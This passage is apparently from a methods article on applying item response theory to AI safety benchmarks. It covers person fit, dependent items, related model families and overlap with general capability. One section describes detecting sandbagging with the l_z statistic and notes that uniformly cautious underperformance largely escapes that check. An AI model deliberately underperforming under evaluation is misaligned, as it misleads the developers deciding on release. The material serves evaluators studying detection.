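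The 13 flags depend on estimates of *θ* from a one-dimensional fit, and Stewart and colleagues don't specify which. If they used the 2PL, which fitted worse than the Rasch model, its errors affect both the matching and the simulated cutoff, and the contrast between 13 and 1 could partly reflect a bad fit under the single score. Repeating the test with Rasch estimates would settle this with little extra work.

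### Person fit and altered behavior under test

IRT can also identify individual AI models with improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones, even if their total scores look ordinary. Psychometricians call this person fit analysis and use it to find examinees who copied answers or responded carelessly.

The usual statistic, *l*_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the whole pattern at the model's estimated *θ*. The analyst subtracts the value expected at that *θ* and divides by its standard deviation:

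*l*_z = (*l* − E(*l*))/SD(*l*).

Strongly negative values mean the pattern is less likely than expected. Suppose an AI model should pass each of five easy items with probability 0.9 and each of five hard ones with probability 0.1. The next table compares three patterns that all have a total of 5, and so the same *θ* under the Rasch model.

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | *l*_z |
|---|---|---|
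| 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.05 |
| 2 | 3 | −5.27 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately underperforms or otherwise changes its behavior because it is being tested. They gave models 196 direct requests from HarmBench and instructed them to act more cautiously than usual on all or part of the test. An auditor who knew the item parameters but had no normal results from the suspect model flagged any run whose *l*_z fell below the 10th percentile of 171 models run without such instructions. By construction, that cutoff wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models.

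The test caught 80% to 100% of the runs in which behavior changed selectively, depending on how the instructions were phrased. It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was more cautious throughout. Under the formula, a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary model with a higher *θ*, and its pattern is quite plausible at that position. The 35% is an average across three phrasings, one with 70% detection and the other two with about 20%. The rate for each phrasing comes from ten or eleven runs, so an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%.

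Uniform caution is easier to detect with a record of the model's earlier behavior. Uniform caution raised the estimated *θ* by a median of 1.69 logits, while selective caution raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. Comparing a 40-item test with the earlier estimate flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every type. But a developer deciding on the first release of a new AI model has no earlier estimate. An evaluator could compare the model with versions saved during its training, although a real change from further training would look the same as sandbagging.

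A third check compares an endpoint's individual responses with a stored set from the model it is supposed to serve. This helps establish that the tested and released models are the same, which a score often cannot do. Among 8,911 pairs of AI models, 41 were too close for a 40-item test to separate on any of the eight benchmarks, but those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this check in their repeat runs on 16 endpoints and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

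A flag is also weak evidence when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 AI models sandbag selectively, and the test flags 90% of them but also about 10% of the honest models. It then flags 4 or 5 sandbagging models and 9 or 10 honest ones, so about two flags in three are false. An honest model may fit badly because its training was unusual or because the items measure more than one thing.

The sandbagging models in this experiment were all instructed to sandbag, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to behave differently during tests might be harder to catch. The experiment also covered only excessive caution on a refusal benchmark, not hidden skill on a capability test. *l*_z should have the same weakness on capability tests, because a model that consistently performs like a less capable one gives answers that fit the item response model. A good *l*_z therefore cannot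 rule out that a low score on dangerous capabilities is deliberate.

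## Items and AI models that are not independent

The standard errors of an item response model are correct only if each additional item and AI model adds independent evidence. Safety tests often violate both conditions, because evaluators write items in groups and developers release AI models in families.

### Items that share more than the latent variable

For two items, local independence at a fixed *θ* means that

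P(pass both | *θ*) = P(pass item 1 | *θ*) × P(pass item 2 | *θ*).

Suppose many AI models with the same *θ* take two items, and half of them pass each one. If the items have only *θ* in common, a quarter of the models should pass both. If 40% pass both, φ among these equally able models is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6, so the items must have something else in common.

Items are often dependent because their wording is similar. A model that misunderstands one version of a prompt will probably misunderstand a paraphrase too. Tasks that run in the same simulated computer network share its bugs, so one broken tool can make a model fail several tasks at once. A biased judge also makes the scores of different items correlated, which can inflate Cronbach's alpha.

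When one step of an attack unlocks the next, results on the two steps are correlated even if the AI models tested are equally skilled. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of finding a password and, if it finds it, a 50% chance of using it successfully. If the steps are scored as two items, their pass rates are 0.5 and 0.25, and no model passes only the second. The correlation between the items is (0.25 − 0.125)/√(0.25 × 0.1875) = 0.58.

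### What copies and shared scenarios do to the error

The simplest case of dependence is an exact copy. Ten items with a mean correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 10 × 0.2/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71. If the evaluator enters each item twice, 10 of the 190 pairs correlate at 1 and the other 180 at 0.2. The mean correlation is then 0.242, and alpha rises to 0.86. Every AI model's total doubles, so the percentage scores and the ranking do not change. Ten new items of the same quality would have raised alpha only to 0.83, so an evaluator who selects items by their effect on alpha would choose the copies.

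Items in a shared scenario are less extreme. If groups of *m* items have a residual correlation of *ρ* within each group, the error variance of the mean score is larger than for independent items by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Fifty items in ten scenarios of five, with *ρ* = 0.5, have a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so they carry as much information as 50/3, or about 17, independent items. Adding items to the same scenarios barely helps, because ten scenarios cannot provide more information than 10/0.5 = 20 independent items, however many items each contains. An evaluator with time to write more items should therefore write them for new scenarios.

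A clustered standard error estimates this loss from the results themselves. Suppose an AI model passes 30 of the fifty items, and its totals in the ten scenarios are 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. If the items were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the 95% interval would run from 46 to 74. The clustered version takes each scenario's deviation from the average total of 3, squares these ten deviations and adds them up, which gives 40. The standard error is √40/50 = 0.126, or 12.6 points, and the interval runs from 35 to 85. A cut score of 40 lies outside the first interval and inside the second. (With only ten scenarios, even the second is somewhat too narrow.)

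This calculation treats the scenarios as a sample of those that evaluators could have written. To compare two AI models on the same items, the evaluator applies the formula to the differences between their results. A scenario that is equally hard for both models then does not add to the error.

### Detecting dependence with residual correlations

The standard check for dependence between two items is Yen's Q3, the correlation between the items' residuals across the AI models. A residual is an AI model's result on an item (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus the chance of passing that the measurement model predicts. If the predicted chance is 0.8, the residual is 0.2 for a pass and −0.8 for a fail. The next table shows the calculation for six invented AI models and two equally difficult items.

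| AI model | Predicted chance on both items | Result, item 1 | Result, item 2 | Residual, item 1 | Residual, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| G | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| H | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| I | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| J | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| K | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The products of the residuals sum to 0.86 and the squares sum to 1.86 for each item, so Q3 is 0.86/1.86 = 0.46.

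Analysts commonly look more closely at any pair of items with a residual correlation above 0.2. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a test for students, found two pairs past that threshold in either direction, at 0.24 and −0.23. The researchers read the items and dismissed the negative correlation, since a shared cause would normally make a residual correlation positive.

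Q3 is slightly negative on average even when the items are independent. The estimate of *θ* comes from the same items, so a model that beats the prediction on some of them must fall short on others. With *k* items the average is about −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.2 for six items. Analysts therefore often subtract the average over all pairs and call the result adjusted Q3. They can also leave both items out when they estimate *θ*, but then any error in *θ* shifts both residuals the same way and creates a positive bias. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) computed Q3 the second way, for pairs of verdicts on different criteria of a rubric, and reports that the values are biased with 48 responses. To account for this, it compares the real Q3 with values from data simulated from the fitted measurement model, in which the verdicts are independent.

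That comparison matters for safety benchmarks because they are run on few AI models. With 81 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.11, so nearly 4% of independent item pairs exceed 0.2 by chance. If all 79,003 item pairs in HarmBench were independent, about 2,900 would still exceed that threshold.

Items in large benchmarks can also look more independent on Q3 than they are. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a mean Q3 of 0.004 for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.002 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 1% of HellaSwag's pairs and 0.2% of GSM8K's had an adjusted Q3 above 0.2. The paper attributes these pairs to shared templates or topics and concludes that local independence holds reasonably well. But in a test of 1,000 items in groups of five, only 0.4% of the pairs lie within a group. If residuals correlate at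 0.5 within groups and at zero between them, the mean over all pairs is 0.002, but the design effect is 3. For a total score, the design effect depends on the mean residual correlation multiplied by the number of items, so a mean near zero is reassuring only in a short test.

Items from different benchmarks can also be dependent. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly sampled items from six capability benchmarks and tested every pair in each sample for an association that the measurement model did not account for. Some associations remained under all six model structures they fitted, including some between items from different benchmarks.

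*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses another method, a latent-space item response model, which gives every AI model and every item a position in a shared space. The chance of passing an item depends on *θ* and the item's difficulty, as in the Rasch model, and also falls with the distance between the AI model and the item. Items end up close together when the same AI models do unexpectedly well or badly on them, so an evaluator can look for clusters without first guessing which items belong together.

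### Small factors and inflated discriminations

Suppose fifty items, five in each of ten scenarios, all measure one trait, and the trait alone makes any two items correlate at 0.3. A residual correlation of 0.5 between items in the same scenario raises their correlation to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is then 17.1, the next nine are 2.1, and the other forty are 0.35. Without the shared scenarios, every eigenvalue after the first would be 0.7. The Kaiser rule therefore gives ten factors for one trait, and so does parallel analysis if the pool of models is large enough.

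Whether to call such factors spurious depends on what the scenario contributes. If five tasks in a simulated hospital network form a factor, the factor might reflect skill with medical databases or a quirk of that simulation. An evaluator can find out by building a second hospital network with different software and checking whether the factor carries over to the new tasks, as it should if it reflects a skill.

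Dependence distorts discriminations too, because the measurement model can mistake what two items share for the latent variable itself. Take three items that each load 0.5 on a trait, so that they should correlate at 0.25. If items 1 and 2 are near-copies and correlate at 0.9, the one-factor solution is

*λ*₁ = *λ*₂ = √(0.9 × 0.25/0.25) = 0.95 and *λ*₃ = √(0.25 × 0.25/0.9) = 0.26.

In the two-parameter logistic model, the copies' discriminations rise from about 1.0 to 5.1, and the third item's falls to about 0.5. Since an item's information at its own difficulty is *a*²/4, each copy appears 27 times as informative as it is. An adaptive test would pick both copies early and report high precision after two questions, even though the second question only repeats the first.

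Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their discriminations by refitting the measurement model to a second half of the AI models. That check doesn't reveal this problem, because the two items are near-copies in both halves and so their discriminations are inflated in both.

### Scoring related items as one unit

The simplest remedy is to add up the items in each group and treat the total as one score. In this example, alpha is 0.96 for the fifty items but 0.88 for the ten scenario totals, and 0.88 is the true reliability. Factor analysis is also easier with the totals, because there are 45 correlations to explain instead of 1,225.

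If the groups are unknown, Q3 can help build them. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applies item response theory to university grades. It merges two courses into one when their residual correlation (Q3) is positive and above a threshold, then recalculates Q3 and repeats until no pair exceeds the threshold. It also warns that low Q3 values do not guarantee local independence.

A total hides which items in the group a model passed. Testlet models keep that information (a testlet is a group of items with shared material) by adding a term *u* for each combination of AI model and scenario:

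P(pass) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* + *u* − *b*)).

If an AI model happens to do well in one scenario, *u* accounts for that, and five passes there no longer count as five separate pieces of evidence about *θ*. A bifactor model does the same but lets each item depend on its scenario to a different degree. Both approaches need more parameters, which are hard to estimate with about a hundred AI models, so scenario totals are probably the safer choice at that size.

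For an attack chain, the evaluator can fit each step using only the AI models that reached it. Steps that a model never reached are then treated as missing data instead of failures, and the artificial correlation of 0.58 disappears. An evaluator can also start separate runs from points where the earlier steps are already complete. This takes more computing time but shows whether a model that always fails at the first step could have carried out the rest.

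The evaluator should remove exact copies of items, choosing which to drop before looking at the results. Paraphrased items are worth keeping if the average of their scores counts as one item, because averaging reduces the influence of wording.

### AI models from the same family

The AI models in the results table are also not independent of one another. A developer may release several snapshots of a model, offer each at several effort settings and train a smaller model on its outputs (distillation). Other people then fine-tune or merge the open-weight versions. Hardy and colleagues call the resulting leaderboard entries pseudo-replication, because many of them derive from a small number of base models.

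A dataset can have many more rows than distinct AI models. One dataset that Anand analyzed has 59 "systems" from 12 AI models, each in three prompt configurations, plus 23 reruns of identical systems. Anand included the reruns deliberately because any significant difference between identical systems is a false alarm. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, has 134 rows according to Stanford AIMS Lab, but each row is a combination of a model and a scaffold. The 421 rows in Zhu's leaderboard study are also configurations, and some share a base model.

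The design effect also applies to AI models. If 81 models came in nine families of nine, and results on an item correlated at 0.5 within each family, the design effect would be 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. For estimating the item's pass rate, the 81 models would then count as about 16 independent models. Uneven groups can have a similar effect. In the HarmBench audit, 21 of the 81 models came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. If results correlated at 0.5 within each of those two groups, the pool would count as about 19 independent models, even if the other 49 were all unrelated.

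### Evidence of shared errors

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure will differ between benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, tested on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

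On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, but two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Frontier models may therefore agree more often than older, weaker models, even if each comes from a different company. Model names also don't reliably show shared ancestry. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

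These percentages overstate the dependence that matters for a measurement model. Some wrong answers attract almost every model, so even unrelated models can agree on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this with 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they use the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer, and count only the agreement beyond that. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

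The relatedness of two models was also measured without using their ancestry, by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts together. The better the combined text compresses, the more patterns the answers share. After correction for character frequencies, excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared errors.

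Correlated errors are not always evidence of a common origin. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and describes them as strikingly high for models from different developers. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give independent answers scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If half of the events happen, the outcome contributes a shared variance of 0.25 to both errors and each forecaster's answers add 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8.

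An evaluator can estimate how related two AI models are on a particular risk index by correlating the two *models'* residuals across items, whereas Q3 correlates two items' residuals across models. The residuals already account for difficulty and *θ*, so questions that every model tends to get wrong don't inflate the correlation. With 398 items the standard error is about 0.05, and clusters of related models should be detectable even where developers have not disclosed the relationships.

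Scores can also be biased when the judge is related to the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used models as judges by treating each one's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. This overstatement was sometimes much larger for models from the judge's own developer. A risk index could be biased in this way if a judge misses the same hazards as the model it grades.

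### Effects on the statistics

The next table compares 81 independent AI models with nine families of nine models each, again assuming a correlation of 0.5 within families. The last two rows also assume that the families are equally alike in everything that affects the scores.

| Quantity | 81 independent models | Nine families of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a 50% pass rate | 5.6 points | 12.4 points |
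| Standard error of the correlation between two unrelated items | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Average χ² of a correct factor model with 7 degrees of freedom | 7 | 21 |
| Largest eigenvalue of 50 unrelated items | about 3 | about 6 |

The loss is smaller for correlations than for pass rates because both items have to vary by family to create a false correlation. The design effect is then 1 + 8 × 0.5² = 3, which is still enough to invalidate a test of fit. A χ² of 21 on 7 degrees of freedom gives an RMSEA of √(14/(7 × 80)) = 0.16, so an analyst would reject a factor model that is exactly right. About 15% of independent item pairs, or nearly 12,000 of HarmBench's pairs, would also have a Q3 above 0.2.

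Parallel analysis overestimates the number of factors when AI models come in families, because its random data have independent rows. With 50 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3 in the random data but 6 in the real data, and several more would exceed their thresholds. The extra "factors" would only reflect the families. Shuffling each column to make the comparison data causes the same problem, because it breaks up the families. If the families are equal in size, the analyst can instead keep each family's nine results together as a block when shuffling, which preserves the resemblance within each family. The eigenvalue check in the HarmBench audit compared the real data with independent random rows, so related AI models may explain some of the eigenvalues that exceeded its cutoff.

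An ordinary bootstrap draws rows at random with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and uses the spread over many repetitions as the statistic's uncertainty. With nine families of nine members each, the bootstrap's interval for a pass rate would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

### Remedies for related AI models

When fitting the measurement model, the most transparent remedy is to keep one row per base model. The analyst should set the rule for choosing rows in advance, such as using the highest effort setting for every model, because picking rows after seeing the scores could bias the result. For the release decision, the developer still needs the score of the most dangerous configuration, even if that row was not used to calibrate the items.

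Resampling by family keeps all the rows. The analyst draws whole families with replacement, so members of a family enter or leave the sample together. Tieman and Markou faced a similar problem, because their 38 models form 703 pairs and each model appears in 37 of them. They resampled models instead of pairs, 2,000 times, and found that the link between similarity and shared errors was distinguishable from zero on four of the ten benchmarks. Their headline result is a rank correlation of −0.216 between dissimilarity and shared errors, with an interval from −0.309 to −0.122. They calculated it differently, treating the ten benchmark estimates as separate observations. All ten come from the same 38 models, so the interval probably understates how much the result would vary with a different set of models.

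Prediction tests also need to account for related models. If an analyst holds out a random quarter of the AI models, a held-out model from a family of nine has on average six siblings in the data used for fitting. An extra dimension that only separates one developer's models from the rest would then improve predictions and look like a real attribute. Holding out whole developers removes this advantage and is closer to predicting results for a new company's first model. But it also leaves a smaller and more uneven calibration set. For example, leaving OpenAI out of the HarmBench audit would remove a quarter of the pool.

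Preston Botter, a coauthor of that audit, describes eight open problems in *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems*, a 2026 article in the journal *Measurement*. Stewart and colleagues cite three of them as reasons to limit their own analysis. For example, they argue against graded scoring because the pool of AI models is small and the models are related, and they point out that good predictions would not show whether the estimated thresholds are right. They also question whether anyone can estimate separate item parameters for groups as small and closely related as the models of one developer. They add that the same problem affects their simpler tests for differential item functioning. An analyst can at least simulate model families of the expected size with known item parameters and check whether the planned method recovers those parameters.

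Hierarchical models include the families in the measurement model. Hardy and colleagues express each AI model's latent abilities as the sum of effects of its size, its type of tuning and its contributor (roughly, whoever submitted it to the leaderboard), plus a remainder. In a separate breakdown of the benchmark scores, contributors accounted for 8.6% of the variance and architecture for 4.2%. The ranking on the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one AI model from the original top 1% of more than 4,000 remained in the top 1%. Contributor effects explain only part of that change, because the new ranking also replaces the average score with a general factor.

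A developer should use a statistical model with a family effect to get accurate standard errors and item parameters, but should not subtract that effect from the score of the AI model under review. If one company's training methods make all its models better at hacking, those models are more dangerous, and an index adjusted for the developer would not show the added danger.

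## Telling risk apart from general capability

A risk index can pass all the checks so far and still measure the wrong attribute. Suppose its hacking tasks are independent, each AI model in the pool comes from a different family, and one latent variable explains the results. That variable may be hacking skill, or it may be general capability, which also raises scores on harmless tests. If it is general capability, a developer would learn little from the index that an ordinary leaderboard doesn't already show.

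### Convergent and discriminant validity

A score has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other constructs. For example, two hacking benchmarks written independently should rank the same AI models similarly. A school mathematics test should produce a ranking less similar to either of theirs.

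Measurement error weakens correlations, so a weak correlation between a risk index and a general capability index doesn't establish discriminant validity. If two attributes correlate at *ρ*, and their measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the observed correlation is about *ρ*√(*R*₁*R*₂). Suppose hacking skill and general capability correlate at 0.9. If the hacking index has a reliability of 0.4 and the general index has a reliability of 0.9, the evaluator sees a correlation of 0.9 × √0.36 = 0.54. The hacking index then looks fairly distinct from general capability only because it is noisy.

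### What a mixed pool does to correlations

The opposite error is more common with AI models, because most pools mix small old models with large new ones. Suppose half the models in a pool are old and half are new. Within each half, skill in virology and skill in persuasion are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the new models score 3 points higher on each skill. Across the whole pool, the gap between the halves adds (3/2)² = 2.25 to each variance and to the covariance, so the two skills correlate at 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

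A partial correlation is what remains between two indicators after the analyst removes what each shares with a third variable:

partial *r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)).

In the example, each skill has a correlation of 0.83 with the model's generation, so the numerator is 0.69 − 0.83 × 0.83 = 0, which is correct.

However, the analyst needs to control for the right variable. If only parameter count is available, and it correlates at 0.6 with each skill, the partial correlation is (0.69 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.52, which is still substantial even though the two skills are unrelated within a generation. Restricting the pool to recent models avoids this problem, but leaves fewer models and less spread in their scores.

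### When overlap is a flaw

In *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case against overlap between safety benchmarks and general capability. They standardized the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. Each model's position on this component was its capabilities score. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and computed its rank correlation with the capabilities score.

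For comparison, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.675, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how much people like a model's answers and often served as tests of alignment, correlated with capability at 0.787 and 0.621. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same. Many of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, and Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new ones report this correlation. (With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one from about 0.01 to 0.68, so the cutoff can only sort the clear cases.)

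Ren and colleagues mostly object that a laboratory can train a larger model and claim progress on safety without having worked on it. A release decision, however, depends on how much danger remains, not on who deserves credit for reducing it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, which benefits users whatever the reason.

Overlap with general capability is still a serious flaw in an index of propensity or safeguards. If a test of honesty or ethics mainly measures whether a model understands the questions, a capable model with bad tendencies will do well on it, and that is the kind of model a developer most needs to catch.

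An index of dangerous capabilities should overlap with general capability. Breaking into a computer system takes coding, planning and reading comprehension, so a hacking index unrelated to general capability would look suspicious. Ren and colleagues count more dangerous knowledge as less safe, so a test of it should correlate negatively with general capability. They read a negative correlation as a sign that models become less safe as they become more capable.

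An index of dangerous capability should be judged by how much it adds to a general capability index. Suppose a new hacking test correlates at 0.80 with a general index and at 0.85 with an existing hacking index, and the two indices correlate at 0.80. The general index explains 0.80² = 64% of the variance in the new test. The partial correlation between the hacking index and the new test is (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.58, so adding the hacking index explains another 0.58² × 36% = 12%. That is a third of the variance the general index left unexplained, so the hacking index is useful despite its 0.80 correlation with general capability, which would count heavily against a measure of safeguards.

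### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 AI models

The broadest evidence on the overlap comes from Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, on 53 AI models from 31 families. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. They cut long benchmarks to 1,000 items.

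Desai and colleagues then grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias). They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended on whether a model followed the answer format. They correlated the models' rankings on every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

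If the labels are right, benchmarks with the same label should correlate strongly, and more strongly than benchmarks with different labels. The next table gives the main results, including separate checks on older and newer models. All figures are rank correlations or differences between them.

| Result | All 53 models | 27 released before October 2024 | 26 released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement within capability concepts minus agreement within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
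| Agreement within capability concepts minus agreement between them | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Four safety concepts: correlation with capability minus correlation with other safety concepts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

Capability benchmarks pass the convergent test but fail the discriminant one. A reasoning benchmark correlates as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Summarization is the exception, and the second row leaves it out. Safety benchmarks often fail the convergent test. Many pairs of benchmarks in the same category (refusal, safety detection or bias) had correlations near or below zero. A label such as "bias" may cover several attributes, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Either way, an evaluator who needs a bias component for a composite index cannot expect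 every bias benchmark to produce the same ranking.

The third row compares the sizes of correlations, regardless of sign, for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior. Desai and colleagues suggest that some of these benchmarks may actually measure capability, but a difference of 0.04 is small, and ethics and privacy have only two benchmarks each.

The unsafe behavior category also mixes different kinds of tests. Its tests of flattery and attitudes to power measure propensity, or how a model tends to behave, while WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A strong link with general capability is expected for WMDP because it tests knowledge, but would be a flaw in the propensity tests.

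Refusals can also hide a dangerous capability on WMDP. Desai and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so it could score at most 33.4%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%. In a pool of models with many such refusals, WMDP scores would correlate less with general capability, and WMDP would seem to have gained discriminant validity.

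### One trait or two for each pair

Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 37 benchmarks with pass/fail items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one Rasch model with a shared latent variable and another with a separate latent variable for each benchmark. They used both models to predict held-out responses and measured how much the separate variables raised the AUC, which shows how well the predictions distinguish passes from fails.

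| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean gain in AUC from separate variables |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behavior (reversed) and capability | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

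All the gains look tiny, partly because differences in item difficulty account for much of the predictive accuracy in both versions. Comparing the rows is more informative than judging any one of them. A shared variable works about as well for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark as for two capability benchmarks. This is better evidence of overlap than the 0.04 in the earlier table.

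The last row is harder to interpret. A Rasch model assumes that a higher *θ* improves the expected score on every item, so it fits badly when a higher *θ* raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on another. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior for this reason, but they do not describe doing so for refusal and over-refusal. A general tendency to refuse could by itself produce good scores on refusal and bad ones on over-refusal. In the eight-benchmark solution described earlier, refusal and over-refusal benchmarks loaded on a single factor with opposite signs. The gain of 0.062 may therefore reflect the direction of scoring more than the need for a second attribute.

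### Labels, content and scoring method

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks have the wrong label. In BBQ, a model reads a short, often ambiguous story and answers a question that invites a stereotype. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

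The mean correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ was the only bias benchmark from the study's list that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its accuracy score could improve from one release to the next just because the new model reasons better.

To support that reading, Desai and colleagues would need to control for general capability before comparing correlations, which they leave to future work. Bias benchmarks correlate weakly with each other, so any bias benchmark that depends somewhat on general capability will correlate more with reasoning tests than with other bias benchmarks. A partial correlation could show whether BBQ is related to other bias benchmarks once capability is held fixed.

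They also report that, across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicts similarity better than a shared concept does. When they defined format only by whether a language model scored the benchmark, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. But format and concept are hard to separate here, because every benchmark scored by a language model tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are scored that way. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks are all scored without a language model and correlate strongly, probably because capable models do well on both, but the regression treats that agreement as an effect of format.

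Most of the direct evidence for a format effect therefore comes from that one exception, a multiple-choice version of a refusal test. Its results resemble those of other multiple-choice tests, which suggests a format effect, but choosing the safer of two options may take a different ability from declining a request.

### Adjusting for size

Parameter count is the obvious variable to control for when developers publish it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The subtasks had a mean rank correlation of 0.64, and the largest factor in a five-factor solution accounted for 72% of their shared variance. A curve based on the logarithm of parameter count explained 47% of the variance in that factor.

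Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against parameter count for each subtask, subtracted it, and correlated the residuals. The mean correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The partial correlation formula gives this drop if parameter count explains about 31% of the variance in every subtask, since (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.48. The actual shares ranged from 12% to 52%.

So size accounts for less than half of the overlap. The rest isn't necessarily a general ability, because parameter count leaves out training data quality and much else that improves a model on all subtasks at once. Kearns's prediction test suggests that these omissions are large. For the top-scoring fifth of models on a withheld subtask, predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for predictions from capabilities estimated on the other subtasks.

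Kearns also finds that the largest factor's share falls from 72% to 41% when the scores are transformed to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve. The share is still 41% when the measurement model also lets size influence the factors. A reader who sees only the result with both changes could wrongly attribute the drop to the adjustment for size. An evaluator who reports that a general factor "shrinks after adjustment" should always show the result of each step separately.

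### Adjusting for release date

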